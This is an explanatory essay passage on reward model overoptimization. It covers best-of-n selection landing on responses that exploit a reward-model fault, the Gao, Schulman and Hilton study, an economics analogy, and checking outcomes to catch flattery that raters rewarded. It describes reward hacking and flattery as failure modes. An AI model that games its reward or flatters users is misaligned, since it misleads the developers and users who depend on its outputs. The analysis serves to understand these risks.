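Small errors can matter more in a target than in a forecast. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a fault in a reward model and scores 10, higher than any other response, although its true value is −5. If a researcher uses the reward model to estimate the average value of the responses, this fault adds only 0.015 to the estimate. But if a developer samples 1,000 responses and uses the one with the highest score, the developer has a 63% chance of picking one that exploits the fault.

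Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimized a language model against a smaller reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Because the large model stood in for people, the experiment shows how the problem can develop but not how much human users would lose.

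Governments also use representative agents to choose policies, so this difference is one of degree. In Chang and colleagues' simulated economy, a government that maximized the representative household's welfare would have cut the labour tax, a policy whose benefits the model overstated. Training an AI system can search through far more options than a government compares, which creates more chances to select one whose benefits are overstated.

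Testing is easier in AI than in economics. Economists can rarely rerun an economy, and a government may wait years to learn the effects of a tax change, which other events will obscure. A developer can show new people a trained model's responses before release, compare how different groups react, and train the model again.

New ratings may repeat the original error, because people who reward flattery during training may also reward it in the test. Kazeev and Phan recommend checking results instead, such as whether a forecast was accurate or a treatment worked. This can expose advice that people liked but that did not help them, though it cannot settle a disagreement about which result matters. For example, one student may want a course that leads to a high income, while another wants one that leads to an independent life.
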